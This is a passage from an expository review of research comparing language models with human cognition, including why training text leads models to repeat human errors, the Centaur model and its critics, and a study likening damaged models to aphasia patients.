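Suppose 70% of the answers to a question in the training text make the same mistake and the other 30% are correct. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 90% and the mistake 10% would have an average surprisal of 2.37 bits on those answers, compared with 0.88 bits for a model that matched the proportions in the text. Because training reduces surprisal, it pushes the model towards the human mistake, even if the model has the information to avoid it. Lin and colleagues explained in this way why models repeat popular falsehoods, and Opedal and colleagues think that training text is the most likely source of two biases that models show when solving word problems. Later tuning can reward correct answers instead, which would explain why some human-like errors disappear from stronger models.

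This argument is most convincing when people have already written down the mistake. But nobody had written answers to the problem about stew on the table, so a model could not have copied them. To predict errors on new problems, a model may have to compute something like what people compute. For example, the easiest way to predict how a child who forgets to carry will answer 47 + 38 is to add the columns without carrying, which gives 75.

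But a model can predict people's choices well without sharing the process behind them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the chances swap without warning. People usually switch to the better option after several rounds. If someone switches once in 100 rounds, a rule that always predicts their previous choice is right in 98 of its 99 predictions. The rule doesn't take rewards into account, though, so if it were used to play the game, it would never switch.

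This rule requires the person's earlier choices. Gemma was given no human answers with the stove problems, so it could not have used it. It must have computed something that varies between problems roughly as human errors do. For instance, it might have associated teapots with liquid. If the same association misleads people, people and Gemma share at least that part of the process. If people suspect that an "empty" teapot still has some tea in it, they reach the same answer through a different process.

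### Centaur

Centaur is the largest attempt to teach a language model to behave like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text. It contains about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted those choices, not the instructions around them. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the team had "essentially taught it to mimic the choices".

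Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the actual choices of participants left out of its training, calculated from the published scores. Specialised psychological models assigned 57%, and the original Llama 56%. Centaur also predicted choices well when the story in a task changed from a treasure hunt by spaceship to one by flying carpet. It predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although Psych-101 included no experiments on logic, but it still gave those answers a typical probability of only about 19%.

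These results make Centaur a useful predictor, but critics doubt that it reveals much about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same method could fit behaviour that no human shows, such as remembering long lists better than short ones, which a theory of memory rules out. If the method could have fitted data from any process, its success on the experiments it learnt from is not evidence for one process over another. Predicting choices in new experiments is stronger evidence, because the training did not guarantee it.

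Bowers and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. According to ArnoldIT, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and it could be made to give response times of 1 millisecond. The digits are in the text Centaur receives, so the test is like letting a person look at the list, which makes it a poor way to compare memory. It is still a fair test of whether Centaur simulates people, who would have to remember the list. The response time is weaker evidence, because Centaur has no representation of how long a mental step takes and can only write down a number. Centaur can still help predict which choices will take people longer. Binz and colleagues found that people tended to be slower when Centaur's predictions were less certain, and that Centaur's uncertainty predicted response times better than Llama's.

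Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur behaves like a participant when it makes all the choices itself. For the game with the swap, they used choices generated by a standard learning formula instead of human data. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well than Llama when playing by itself, and in some runs it never switched. In a second game, people try out uncertain options more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur, but Binz and colleagues had reported that it earned about as much as people in this game and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, so it remains unclear how human-like Centaur's play is.

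Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand the instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose J every time. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the list of past choices, it still beat those models on two tasks. Centaur can evidently predict a good deal from regularities in people's choices, such as how often they repeat themselves. The test with the false order is less informative, because the choices recorded after the order showed that the participant was not obeying it, so a good predictor should ignore it too.

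The argument is partly about what psychologists want from a model. Lupyan told The New York Times that the goal is understanding, not prediction, and Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind. Binz hopes it can serve as a benchmark, since it shows how much of people's behaviour a theory could in principle predict.

### Judging people and models by the same standard

An observer may call a person's wrong answer to the compass problem a slip but conclude from a model's identical mistake that the model cannot reason. Studdiford and Lupyan object that, by the standard applied to the model, people don't really reason either. This double standard is a form of anthropocentric bias, the tendency to judge all other minds by the human mind.

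Treating human and model errors differently can be justified. People often recognise a mistake when they think again, which suggests that they had the ability but failed to use it (the distinction between competence and performance). But this justifies the different treatment only if the model still fails when given the same chance to reconsider. Also, not all human errors are momentary slips, as the retests in the stove study showed.

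The opposite mistake is to assume that a model works like a person because it gives the same answers. Voudouris and colleagues point to networks that sometimes recognise objects in pictures more accurately than people do. The networks' accuracy can collapse when a picture is changed in ways people cannot see, so matching human accuracy does not mean that they process images as people do.

A fair comparison also requires people and the model to do the same task. Orr and colleagues note that Binz's team never tested people on the written versions of the experiments, which Centaur received. In the original experiments, participants might have seen pictures or had to respond at a certain pace. If people behaved differently with the written versions, some of the apparent match or mismatch with Centaur would come from the change of format.

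### Comparing damaged models with damaged brains

Another way to compare two systems is to damage both and see how they fail. A stroke can cause aphasia, a loss of language ability, and the mistakes that patients make depend partly on where the damage is. One patient may call a sheep a "goat", an error of meaning, while another says "sheeb", an error of sound. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared such errors with those of a damaged model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, which accepts pictures as well as text:

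1. They used data from 214 patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences. From these, they fitted formulas that predict the damage in 24 brain regions from the proportion of each kind of error.
2. They made random changes to the weights in one layer of the model at a time and gave it the same tests.
3. They put the model's error proportions into the formulas, which produced an imaginary brain lesion.
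4. They correlated this lesion with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and did the same with random groups of five.

The similar patients matched better than the random ones in 67.1% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. However, the correlation rose by an average of only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

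Even a large gain would be weak evidence of how the model is organised. The formulas link human errors to human brain damage, so if they work, almost any set of error proportions, even a random one, should lead to a lesion like those of patients with similar errors. Running the analysis on invented proportions would show how much of the gain depends on the model. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. The model's errors of meaning and sound pointed to different brain pathways, as patients' errors do, but the formulas may have carried that difference over from the patients' data.

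The damaged model also made far fewer errors of sound than patients do, probably because it works with tokens and has no step that assembles sounds into words. Fridriksson and colleagues, two of whom have ownership interests in companies with patents on the method, do not claim that the brain and the model share a mechanism. They propose reversing the comparison by starting with each patient's errors and finding which damage to the model best reproduces them. If damage to one set of layers consistently best reproduced the errors of patients who have trouble with meaning, and damage to another set best reproduced those of patients who have trouble with sounds, that would be evidence that the model divides the work of language somewhat as the brain does.
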